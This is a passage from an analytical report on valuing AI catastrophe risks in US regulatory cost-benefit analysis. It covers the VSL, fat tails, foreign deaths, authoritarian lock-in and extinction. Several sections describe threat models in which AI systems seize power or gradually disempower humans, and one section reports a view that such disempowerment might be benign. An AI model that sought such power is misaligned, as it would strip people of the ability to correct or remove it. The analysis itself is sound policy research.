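The usual rule that a project is worth doing if its benefits exceed its costs can fail when a society faces several catastrophes. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck 2017) describes a society that faces five catastrophes, each worth averting on its own, but may do best to avert only three. An agency would be wrong to value the complete removal of AI-designed pandemics, AI-caused wars and AI takeovers separately and then add the results, because the values overlap. For ordinary regulations, the overlap is negligible. If two regulations are each worth 0.28 percent of consumption, their overlap is less than 0.001 percent of consumption.

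Martin and Pindyck don't model a single event that both kills people and damages the economy, as an AI catastrophe might. Such a disaster would be worse than one that killed as many people but left the economy intact. The VSL doesn't cover the survivors' economic losses, so the agency would have to estimate them separately.

The results depend heavily on the value of a statistical life (VSL). Lowering the VSL from seven times lifetime consumption to three roughly halves what people would pay to prevent pandemics. The amount people would pay is also the most the country should spend, not what it has to spend. If pandemic defenses cost far less than 10 percent of consumption, as several studies suggest, the country should pay the lower price.

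### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", published in 2009, poses a more basic problem for cost-benefit analysis. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes it as an argument that the method cannot handle "fat-tailed" risks, in which the probability of an outcome falls too slowly as its severity increases. Weitzman had climate change in mind, but the reasoning would apply to any poorly understood catastrophe.

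Suppose, for example, that each time consumption halves, the harm doubles and the probability halves. Falls to a half, a quarter and an eighth of today's consumption then each add the same amount to the expected loss, as does every further halving, so the total is infinite. By this calculation, society should give up nearly everything it has for the slightest reduction in the risk, which is useless advice for an agency with more than one danger to consider.

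Most of the replies challenge the assumption that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Arrow and Priebsch proposed a welfare measure with a floor, and Millner developed a framework that gives catastrophes less weight. Workers' behavior supports the idea of a floor, since they accept slightly more dangerous jobs for a modest raise, which they wouldn't do if they regarded death as an infinite loss. In Martin and Pindyck's equations, dying is only as bad as losing 88 percent of one's consumption.

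The replies seem sufficient for an endpoint that counts deaths. A catastrophe can't kill more people than are alive, so the expected mortality share can't exceed 100 percent, however fat the tail. Weitzman's problem comes back if the analysis includes harms with no obvious maximum, such as suffering worse than death. Analysts also have to set a floor, and its level can largely determine the result if the worst outcomes account for most of the expected loss.

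### Whether a million deaths at once are worse

A standard analysis multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL), so a million deaths count the same whether they happen together or separately. Rheinberger and Treich call this catastrophe neutrality. For the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse society would prefer that they happen separately, and a catastrophe-accepting one would prefer a single event.

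The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for giving catastrophes extra weight. He compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, an even chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. Each means 200 expected deaths, worth $2.84 billion at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. Sunstein would prioritize the first danger, because losing most of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. The survivors might have no working hospitals, government or food supply.

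Richard Posner, a judge who wrote a book on catastrophes, included a similar judgment in the dollar value he gave each life. He raised the value of a statistical life (VSL) to $28 million to reflect the horror of extinction, which put the loss of a future population of 12 billion at $336 quadrillion.

Of 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. In one study of the London Underground, researchers asked 222 people to compare 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident with the same number in separate accidents. Twenty percent thought the single accident was worse, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were.

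These answers are weak evidence about AI catastrophes. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people, so the survivors would still have had a functioning society. Some of the answers may also be mistakes. People struggle to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, and their choices can change with the wording. When Tversky and Kahneman described a certain and a risky response to an epidemic by how many people would die, 78 percent of participants chose the risky one. When they described the same responses by how many would be saved, 72 percent chose the certain one.

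Fairness is a reasonable motive for preferring shared risks. Suppose a coin toss could decide either whether two people both live or both die, or which one of them dies. Each person has an even chance of survival in both cases. A catastrophe-averse planner would choose the certain single death, but someone who dislikes unequal outcomes might prefer that the two share the same fate. The president and vice president fly separately because the country needs one of them to survive. But Thomas Schelling suggested in 1968 that if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should fly together, because then no one is likely to be left grieving. Extinction would also leave nobody bereaved, so bereavement can't be the main reason it is so bad.

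An agency could include aversion to catastrophes by raising the number of deaths in each event to some power. With a power of 1.2, a single event with a million deaths would count as much as about 16 million separate deaths, and the agency would neglect many ordinary dangers to prevent it. Rheinberger's survey on road accidents implied a power of 0.84, at which the million deaths would count as only about 110,000. The survey wasn't designed for such large numbers, but a small change in the power clearly makes a large difference.

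It seems better to keep the same VSL for every death and estimate the additional damage directly. If a catastrophe would destroy the food supply, the resulting famine deaths belong in the death toll, and the lost output belongs in the economic losses. An agency that also raised the VSL would count some of that damage twice.

### American and foreign deaths

The 2003 Circular keeps foreign deaths out of the main estimate. The 2023 version was broader but didn't make every analysis global. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell says it still focused primarily on citizens and residents but treated effects on foreigners abroad as relevant in a variety of situations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, an agency that chose a global analysis also had to show the domestic effects, unless separating them was impractical.

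Suppose a rule lowers everyone's chance of death by 4 in 10,000, in a world of 8.2 billion people. It prevents about 136,000 expected deaths in the United States and 3.1 million elsewhere. Under the 2003 text, the main estimate is $1.93 trillion, the value of preventing the U.S. deaths. A global analysis under the 2023 text could have added the foreign deaths to the total, but only after the agency had chosen a dollar value for them.

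The total for foreign deaths depends heavily on which country's value of a statistical life (VSL) is used, because people in poorer countries can pay less for safety. Broughel cites estimates by Viscusi and Masterman that put the VSL at around $100,000 in Ethiopia and more than $16 million in Norway. The foreign deaths would come to about $45 trillion at the US value and about $0.3 trillion at the Ethiopian value. A total based on local willingness to pay must lie somewhere between, but many people would object to valuing a foreigner's life at less than 1 percent of an American's. An agency can avoid some of this argument by reporting the number of foreign deaths without a price.

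If the rule would cost less than $1.93 trillion, the domestic estimate alone justifies it. The foreign deaths would matter for a more expensive rule, or if most of the danger fell on other countries. Foreign deaths would also harm Americans, for instance through the collapse of trade, and the 2003 text allows an agency to include that harm in the main estimate.

### Age and years of life

The VSL is the same at every age, but some economists prefer to count the years of life lost. Dividing the VSL of $14.2 million by the 40 years an average adult might have left gives $355,000 a year. The death of someone with ten years left would then be valued at $3.55 million.

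The choice makes little difference for extinction, which kills people of every age in proportion to their numbers, but it could matter a great deal for a partial catastrophe. For example, a pandemic that mainly killed old people would cost about a quarter as much if its typical victim had ten years left to live.

Age also affects how an analyst values deaths in a later catastrophe. Jones lowers his $10 million to $7.5 million for a danger ten years away, because a 40-year-old would by then have only 30 years left. That makes sense for one person deciding what to spend, but an agency shouldn't do the same for the whole population, since in ten years there will be a new group of 40-year-olds.

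Under George W. Bush, the Environmental Protection Agency tried a lower value for the lives of people over 65 in its analysis of an air pollution plan. Critics called it a "senior death discount", and agencies have avoided age adjustments since. OMB removed much of the discussion of life-years from the final 2023 Circular because the research was unsettled.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission made the opposite adjustment for children in 2024, when its guidance doubled the VSL for people under 18 to about $26 million. The higher figure was for use in sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result depends on an assumption. The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, and returned to a single value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it argued that the doubling rested on only a few surveys, some of them foreign and none about product safety. It also objected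 that the VSL would halve on a person's 18th birthday, and that using a method no other agency used would make its rules easier to challenge in court.

The dispute over children's VSL is fairly minor for an AI rule. A little over a fifth of Americans are under 18, so doubling their VSL would raise the benefit of the 4-in-10,000 cut in risk from $1.93 trillion to about $2.3 trillion. By comparison, the 2026 expert panel's forecast for rapid progress leaves a tenfold range in expected deaths, whatever VSL is used.

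## Pricing loss of control and loss of political freedom

The value of a statistical life (VSL) covers only deaths, so it omits much of the danger that some forecasters see. Christiano estimated in 2023 that a ruined future was more than twice as likely as an average person's death.

### What survivors would lose

AI might seize power and leave many people alive, as Greenblatt expects. The survivors could keep their homes, families and incomes, but they could no longer overrule the AI on anything it cared about, and they would have no protection if it stopped caring about them.

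*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any seizure of power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. As AI takes over more of the work, companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. Wages dwindle, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters could try to protect human jobs by law, but the companies that profit from AI would have more and more money to influence politicians and public opinion.

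How much people lose depends on how far disempowerment goes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy toward ends unrelated to people. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Many would presumably die, and the death toll should include them.

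Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial", but an agency would need a numerical estimate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Under lasting authoritarian rule, a few humans stay in charge, and everyone else loses the power to remove the government and probably the freedom to criticize it. Past dictatorships needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A regime that used AI for those jobs might never face such refusals, which is why some researchers worry about authoritarian "lock-in", meaning a regime that nobody can ever remove.

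### A forecast of authoritarian rule

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 expert panel how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently rates two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expects the number to stay at about two. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) turn authoritarian, bringing the total to at least four. The median expert also gives a 5 percent chance that the total reaches five or more. Those who expected higher totals argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

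A US agency would want the probability for the United States alone. The forecast gives a 20 percent chance of two new authoritarian states and a 5 percent chance of at least three, so the expected number is at least 0.55. If the eight countries were equally likely to change, that would imply at least about 7 percent for each, but the risk surely differs between countries. The forecast also includes regimes that last only a few years and regimes that would have arisen without AI, so it isn't a forecast of AI-enabled lock-in.

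### A fraction of the VSL

Regulators already have a way to value harms short of death. The Department of Transportation treats an injury as a fraction of a death, according to how much it reduces the length and quality of a person's life. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the department's truck and bus regulator, lists the current fractions:

| Injury | Fraction of the VSL | Value at a VSL of $14.2 million |
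|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Fatal | 1 | $14.2 million |

An agency could treat disempowerment as an injury to everyone who survives it. If *p* is the probability of the event, *d* is the share of people who die in it and *w* is the harm to each survivor as a fraction of a death, then:

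**expected harm per person = *p* × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *w*)**

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity. The expected harm is 0.025 + 0.025*w*. The last column below gives the value of a rule that removes a hundredth of this risk for 340 million Americans.

| *w* | Expected harm per person, in deaths | Equivalent American deaths | Value of removing a hundredth of the risk |
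|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 8.5 million | $1.21 trillion |
| 0.1 (about a serious injury) | 0.0275 | 9.35 million | $1.33 trillion |
| 0.6 (about a critical injury) | 0.04 | 13.6 million | $1.93 trillion |
| 1 | 0.05 | 17 million | $2.41 trillion |

Setting *w* at 1 instead of 0 only doubles the total in this example, because half of the people die anyway. The choice matters much more when few people die. If disempowerment kills nobody, the expected harm is *p* × *w*, and an agency that sets *w* at zero would assign no value to preventing it. With Christiano's numbers, the expected harm is 20 percent at *w* = 0, about 36 percent at *w* = 0.6 and 46 percent at *w* = 1.

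We can think of *w* as a gamble. If *w* is 0.6, a person should be indifferent between living under the new rulers for certain and taking a 60 percent chance of immediate death with a 40 percent chance of keeping their freedom. Few people would take that gamble to escape an ordinary dictatorship. The International Liberty Institute's *Democracy Erosion Study* (2026) cites an estimate by the V-Dem Institute, a research group, that 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies. That figure includes India, which the expert panel's index counts as a democracy. A *w* of 0.6 for authoritarian rule would mean that about 6 billion people already live with a loss more than half as bad as death. That weight seems far too high for most of them, though a permanent regime with total surveillance could be much worse than today's autocracies.

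Other judgments imply a very low *w*. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths. If the regime rules all 8.2 billion people, that implies a *w* of at least about 0.012.

A *w* above 1 would mean that survivors are worse off than the dead. At *w* = 2, the expected harm in the example is 0.075, which is more than the probability of the takeover. A takeover that killed everyone would then count as better than one that spared half of humanity. This could make sense for a future of endless torture, but an agency that used such a weight should say it has something like that in mind.

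To choose *w*, an agency needs evidence of how much people value their freedom. The injury scale doesn't help, because it has no entry for the loss of a vote.

### Surveys of what free elections are worth

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States in the fall and winter of 2021–2022. Each person saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both. The societies varied at random in whether they had free elections and public health insurance, how equal they were, and how much the respondent would earn. The researchers compared the effect of free elections on the ratings with the effect of income to estimate how much extra income would make up for losing free elections.

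For Americans, the estimate was 219 percent of the average income, or $13,165 a month. However, the incomes offered in the survey ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, a difference of $2,700 a month. The estimate is nearly five times the largest difference that anyone considered.

In spring 2025, the same researchers tried a much wider range of incomes in eight countries, with around 2,000 people in most of them (Adsera, Arenas and Boix, 2026, *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*). This time the societies also differed in how safe people felt walking alone at night. The median American would need 119 percent of the average income, or $7,140 a month, to give up free elections. The figure was 170 percent in Argentina, 46 percent in urban India and 27 percent in urban China. It's unclear how much of the drop in the US figure is due to the new design and how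 much to changing attitudes. The paper also gives inconsistent US figures, with twice the average income in the abstract and about three times in the introduction.

Dividing the yearly price by $355,000, the VSL spread over 40 years, gives a rough *w*. The 2025 survey's $7,140 a month is about $86,000 a year, so *w* is 0.24, close to the value for a severe injury. The earlier survey's $13,165 a month gives 0.45.

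Even with the lower weight, *w* = 0.24, the panel's forecast of a 7 percent chance that the United States turns authoritarian implies an expected harm of about 1.7 percent of a death per person. That is equivalent to 5.7 million American deaths, which is within the range of 3.4 to 34 million implied by the panel's forecast of mass death under rapid progress. If the regime lasted ten years instead of 40, the equivalent would be about 1.4 million deaths. Only the part of this risk that AI adds would count toward the benefits of an AI rule.

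There are several reasons to distrust the weight itself:

- The surveys measure the compensation people would demand, whereas the VSL is based on what they would pay. People often demand a great deal to give up something they already have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* cites experiments from 2019 in which people wanted $17,530 a year to go without search engines. That is about a fifth of the price of free elections in the 2025 survey.
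- The price rises with income, because an extra dollar means less to a richer person. In the 2025 survey, people considering below-average incomes would give up elections for roughly 20 to 50 percent of the national average in most countries, compared with 50 to 100 percent for people considering above-average incomes. If AI makes people much richer, the price of their freedom will probably rise too.
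- Some people may value elections because they expect them to bring prosperity. Democracy Without Borders (2026) describes a survey in which better living standards and well-being were the most common answer about democracy's main purpose in 62 percent of countries. If respondents had this in mind, an agency that added lost income to the price of elections would count some of the same harm twice.

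The respondents also judged only the absence of free elections. They weren't asked about secret police, a regime that nobody could ever remove, or rule by machines.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable survey about avoiding an AI catastrophe. Jones derives the $100,000 figure for avoiding a 1 percent risk of death from the value of a statistical life, not from a survey.

### Lost income

An agency could avoid surveys by estimating how much poorer people would be. This works reasonably well for absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford food or heating. It fails for relative disempowerment, because people might be richer than they are now.

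Suppose the average American consumes $56,000 a year today and would consume $112,000 in an economy that AI systems control. Measured by income, losing control would be a gain of $56,000 per person per year, so an agency would have to count preventing it as a cost. Such growth is plausible. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects rich economies to be growing by 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and at that rate incomes double in about 14 years.

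A better comparison is with a future in which people have the same technology and keep control of it. If they would then consume $150,000 a year, disempowerment costs them $38,000. But nobody knows what that future would look like, and disempowerment could still count as a gain if AI systems ran the economy better than people would. Either way, the calculation covers only what people can buy, so by this measure a generous dictatorship would be an improvement on a poorer democracy.

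Gross domestic product would be an even worse measure than household consumption. Consumer spending is now about 70 percent of US output, so when output rises, people usually benefit. In an economy dominated by AI systems, output could soar while people went hungry.

### Life satisfaction

Surveys of life satisfaction can, in principle, detect losses that don't affect income. In the Gallup World Poll, people rate their lives from 0 to 10. Suppose an average person's rating would fall from 7 to 5.6 after losing political freedom. If a rating of 0 is as bad as death, the person has lost a fifth of the value of life, so *w* is 0.2. If 2 is as bad as death, the loss is 1.4 out of 5 points, and *w* is 0.28. The agency would need evidence for both the size of the fall and the rating at which life is no better than death.

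The measure may not be sensitive enough for this. The world average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely moved in more than a decade, despite Covid-19 and a surge in inflation. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI advances, even though the experts expect rapid progress to bring much more wealth and longer lives. Some of its forecasters worried that AI would cause a "crisis in human purpose", but the medians hardly reflect that worry.

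People also get used to their circumstances, and those born after a loss of control would have nothing to compare their lives with. More worryingly, whoever is in charge could influence how satisfied people say they are. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behavior. If AI persuaded a population to be content, people would report high satisfaction, and an agency that relied on those reports would find no harm.

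Researchers can instead ask people how they would trade one part of life against another. AlphaGalileo's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* describes a US survey in which 896 people chose between pairs such as income and dignity, or convenience and rights. This at least lets people value their rights for reasons other than happiness, though they still have to imagine losing them.

### The prison rape rule

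The U.S. Justice Department had to decide whether to put a price on dignity and constitutional rights in 2012, when it issued standards to prevent rape and other sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities. Its *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) divided abuse into six categories for adults and five for juveniles, and put a dollar value on each.

The department used two methods for the worst category. One relied on a survey that asked Americans how much more tax they would pay to reduce various crimes in their communities by a tenth, which gave $310,000 per adult victim. The other added up the harm to the victim, mainly suffering and lost quality of life but also medical care. Earlier researchers had estimated the suffering and lost quality of life from jury awards and settlements. After adjusting for prison conditions and repeated abuse, the department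 got $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile.

The department priced the victim's own loss of dignity as part of the lost quality of life, but it declined to price the violation of constitutional rights. One organization had asked it to double the $310,000 because the government has a special duty to people it locks up. The department agreed that society might value those rights separately but found no evidence for any particular increase. It also refused to lower the figure to reflect an assumption that the public cares less about prisoners.

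The department described but did not price the remaining benefits, which included less fear among other prisoners and their families, safer workplaces for staff, and less disease after prisoners went home. It wrote that the values of human dignity and equality behind constitutional rights "stand paramount". It could leave these benefits unpriced because preventing a small share of the abuse would justify the rule's cost. Full compliance would cost $468.5 million a year, and preventing the abuse of about 1,671 people a year would be worth that much. The department estimated that more than 209,000 people had been victims in 2008.

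The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Jumps the Shark* called the exercise distasteful and unnecessary. It objected mainly that cost-benefit analysis treats harm as something people might agree to for a price, while rape is a crime because the victim doesn't agree. It also argued that the department would have issued the same rule without the numbers, and that the White House could have waived the analysis.

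The consent objection is stronger against compensation figures than against the tax survey, which asked people what they would pay to prevent crimes against anyone in their community. It applies fairly directly to an AI takeover or a coup, because people would lose their freedom without agreeing to sell it. Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify, because people might willingly choose every AI product and service that led to it without agreeing to the result.

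The precedent is of limited use for AI. The harm the Justice Department priced was large enough to justify its rule, so the unpriced rights only strengthened the case. The same would be true of an AI rule that prevented many deaths. But if a rule mainly protected people from a loss of freedom that killed no one, following the department's example would leave the rule's main benefit unpriced.

### Whether disempowerment has to be bad

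Some people, including at least one of the AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit, think disempowerment might not be bad. Even now, a single vote almost never decides a national election, and most people have no say in what large companies or foreign governments do. If AI systems governed wisely and left people free in their private lives, the average person might mainly notice being richer and healthier. On this view, *w* in the formula would be zero or negative. At *w* = −0.2, the expected harm in the earlier example falls from 0.025 to 0.02.

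This argument is about how well people would live under benevolent AI, but it doesn't show that the benevolence would last. Although individuals have little power today, together they can strike, vote out a government or stop buying a product. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, institutions treat people well largely because of that power. Without it, people's comfort would depend on the goodwill of systems they couldn't correct.

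An agency could count part of this danger as deaths. If a peaceful loss of control later led to everyone's death in a fifth of cases, and life in the other cases was as good as it is today, *w* would be about 0.2 for people who would otherwise have lived just as long. The agency would have to check that the original forecast didn't already include those later deaths. It would also have to decide how to treat people born after the loss of control, since *w* covers only those alive when it happens.

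### Whether freedom has a price in lives

Others object to any *w* because they regard political freedom as a right that no number of lives or dollars can offset. Surveys can't refute this objection, since people may be willing to sell something they ought not to sell. But they do show that many people don't put freedom first. Adsera and colleagues report that in the latest World Values Survey, which covered more than sixty countries, freedom was rated more important than security in only five.

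Taken literally, the view would make regulation impossible, because an agency would have to prefer a rule that lowered the chance of tyranny by one in a billion to a rule that saved a million lives. A more moderate version is that freedom and lives both matter but can't be measured in a common unit, so an agency should report the effect on each and leave the comparison to elected officials. The Justice Department did something close to this with constitutional rights.

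Officials would still have to make the comparison, because a rule against AI catastrophe could itself threaten freedom. Suppose a government took new powers to closely monitor who could use powerful computers, and this lowered everyone's chance of death by 1 in 10,000 but raised the chance of lasting authoritarian rule by 5 in 10,000. With a *w* of 0.24, the added harm would be equivalent to a 1.2-in-10,000 chance of death, so the rule would do more harm than good. With a *w* of 0.1, it would be worthwhile. Even without naming a weight, an official who approved the rule would be implying that *w* was below 0.2, and one who rejected it would be implying that *w* was above 0.2.

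## Human extinction and the people who would never be born

The VSL and the weight for lost freedom cover only people who are alive when a catastrophe happens. Extinction would also prevent all future births, and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought this loss was most of what made extinction bad. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

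In a world of 8.2 billion people, a war that killed 99 percent of them would kill about 8.12 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 82 million more. An agency that multiplied deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL) would find the larger war about 1 percent worse. Parfit thought most people would also see the greater difference between peace and the smaller war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

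His reason is that most of human history may still be to come. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, less than a second would have passed so far. Survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and civilization could continue, but the larger war would prevent all of that future history.

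Parfit names two groups who would agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress toward a just world, and expect the greatest achievements to come in later centuries. This second group can accept the argument without treating each unborn person as a lost life.

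The argument depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. If they recover with probability *q*, and the future is worth so much that the immediate deaths hardly matter by comparison, then the smaller war destroys a share 1 − *q* of the future's expected value, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining *q*. Killing the survivors is therefore the larger loss only if *q* is above one half, and very much larger only if recovery is close to certain.

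Humanity could also die out while Earth is still habitable. If the risk of extinction were 10 percent every century, humanity would last only about another thousand years on average. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, about 130 billion people would still be born in that time, or 16 times the number now alive.

### How the public judges the comparison

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the 99 percent death toll to 80 percent, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, 80 percent dying and 100 percent dying from best to worst. Those who put them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

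The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. In a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share of participants who thought the last step, from 80 to 100 percent, was the greater one.

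| Version | 1,251 British adults | 855 US adults | 196 Oxford students | 71 people focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about how most people answer, at least when nobody prompts them. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long term. This explanation fits the higher figures for zebras and sterility, although the sterility result for Americans could be due to chance. The reminder may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Participants only said which difference was greater, so an agency couldn't derive a monetary value from their answers.

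The same researchers asked 183 Americans in a separate survey whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. Many people may therefore reject the idea that a person never being born is a loss comparable to a death, even if they want humanity to continue.

Later work suggests that views about extinction have little effect on people's priorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two-thirds of American respondents and 70 percent of Chinese respondents thought extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the rest thought it would be neither good nor bad. When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness,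 and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, while the same groups thought the actual likelihood was 5 and 15 percent. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the question for a danger to a city of a million people. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but they didn't give extinction more priority over other issues than the control group did. A short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't raise its priority either.

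### Whose lives an agency can count

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mostly from wages. A roofer who demands more pay for dangerous work is considering a death that the rest of humanity would survive. The wage premium therefore doesn't measure what the roofer would pay to prevent human extinction, and there is no wage data for people who don't exist yet.

Agencies count some people who are not yet born. If AI killed everyone in 2075, an agency could count the death of a child born in 2060 like any other, discounted to the present. But a child who would have been born in 2080 would never exist, and so would not be among the deaths.

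Most of the people who would die in an early catastrophe are already alive. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025. Counting only those people would lower Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the benefit from $646 billion to about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

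In the 2003 Circular, OMB reasoned that future citizens can't take part in today's choices, so an analysis should give their interests some consideration. If a rule has important effects across generations, the agency may add a calculation with a lower discount rate, as long as the rate is above zero and the agency also reports results at 3 and 7 percent. This works for people who will exist with or without the rule, such as the future neighbors of a waste site. OMB gave no method for valuing people whose existence depends on the rule.

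Saying that the neighbors of a waste site would "exist anyway" is a simplification. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries a different policy would have produced different people. A policy that leads to a disaster in the distant future may therefore be worse for nobody, because its victims would never have been born under the alternative. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. He was sure such a policy could still be wrong but admitted he hadn't found the principle that explains why. He suggested hiding the problem from officials who decide on nuclear energy, in case it led them to a worse decision.

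An agency can mostly avoid this problem by counting deaths among whoever is alive at the time. That doesn't help with extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to count.

### Adding future people to the calculation

Jones includes future generations by adding a term to his model of spending against extinction. He replaces *V*, the value of a living person's remaining life in the basic model, with *V* + *W*. *W* is the number of future people, relative to today's population, multiplied by the value of each life. He sets this ratio at 1, so all future generations together are only as large as the population now alive. Each future life counts double because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as the typical 40-year-old in the model.

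This small allowance for the future raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. In his simulations, the average best level rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share of simulations in which it is best to spend nothing falls from 33 to 15 percent. The mismatch of units in the basic model makes all of these spending levels too high. With consistent units, the allowance raises the best level in the main case from zero to a few percent of GDP, so spending is worthwhile in that case only if future generations are counted.

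Jones concedes that choosing a value for *W* raises difficult philosophical questions. The choice can outweigh everything else in the model. Bostrom conservatively estimates humanity's potential at 10 million billion (10¹⁶) future lives. If that number replaces Jones's, optimal spending under the same equation exceeds 95 percent of GDP every year for a decade, even with consistent units.

Jason Matheny counted future lives more directly in a 2007 paper on the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction. This kind of calculation multiplies the reduction in the probability of extinction by the number of people who would live if extinction were avoided. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. In expectation, it saves about a third of a life among Americans alive today, worth $4.8 million. If 10¹⁶ people would live in the future,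 it also saves 10 million future lives, worth $142 trillion at the full VSL without discounting, or nearly five years of US output.

Other researchers have made similar calculations for climate change and pandemics. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden identify two claims behind these calculations. The first is that social value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, regardless of when people live them. The second is that nearly all lives are still to come and will be good on average. They grant both claims but dispute that extinction is unique, since people who die young today also leave fewer descendants. If the population never made up the loss, a disaster that killed 1 percent of humanity might also prevent about 1 percent of all future people from being born.

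The totals are much smaller if the agency discounts future lives as it discounts other benefits. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. If births continued at that rate forever and each counted for one VSL in the year it happened, all those future Americans together would count as much as 51 million people today at a 7 percent discount rate. At 3 percent, they would count as much as 120 million, about a third of the present population. But if the VSL also grew by 3 percent a year as people became richer, that growth would cancel the 3 percent discount and the total would have no limit.

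### What living people would pay for the future

Shulman and Thornley object that arguments from enormous numbers of future people "overshoot", because they justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk as well as more spending on safety. A government that followed them might pay researchers large salaries to stop developing mildly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. To pay for this, it might raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could keep such a policy in place for long.

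They also criticize Matheny for counting future lives while applying a cost-effectiveness threshold meant for ordinary health spending. An analyst who does both will approve far more projects than voters would accept.

Their alternative is to count what living people would pay for the sake of future generations, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. They take the idea from the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Eric Posner, who argue that people lose something when others violate their moral commitments, and that agencies should measure the loss by what people would pay to prevent it. There are precedents. In a 2010 analysis of access for disabled people, the Justice Department considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. In 1989, a federal appeals court rejected an Interior Department measure of environmental damage because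 it ignored the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

Agencies have a reason to be wary of counting altruism in cost-benefit analysis. If I care about my neighbors, I value their safety but also regret what they pay for it, and the two can cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for measures taken today, so there is no such cost to subtract.

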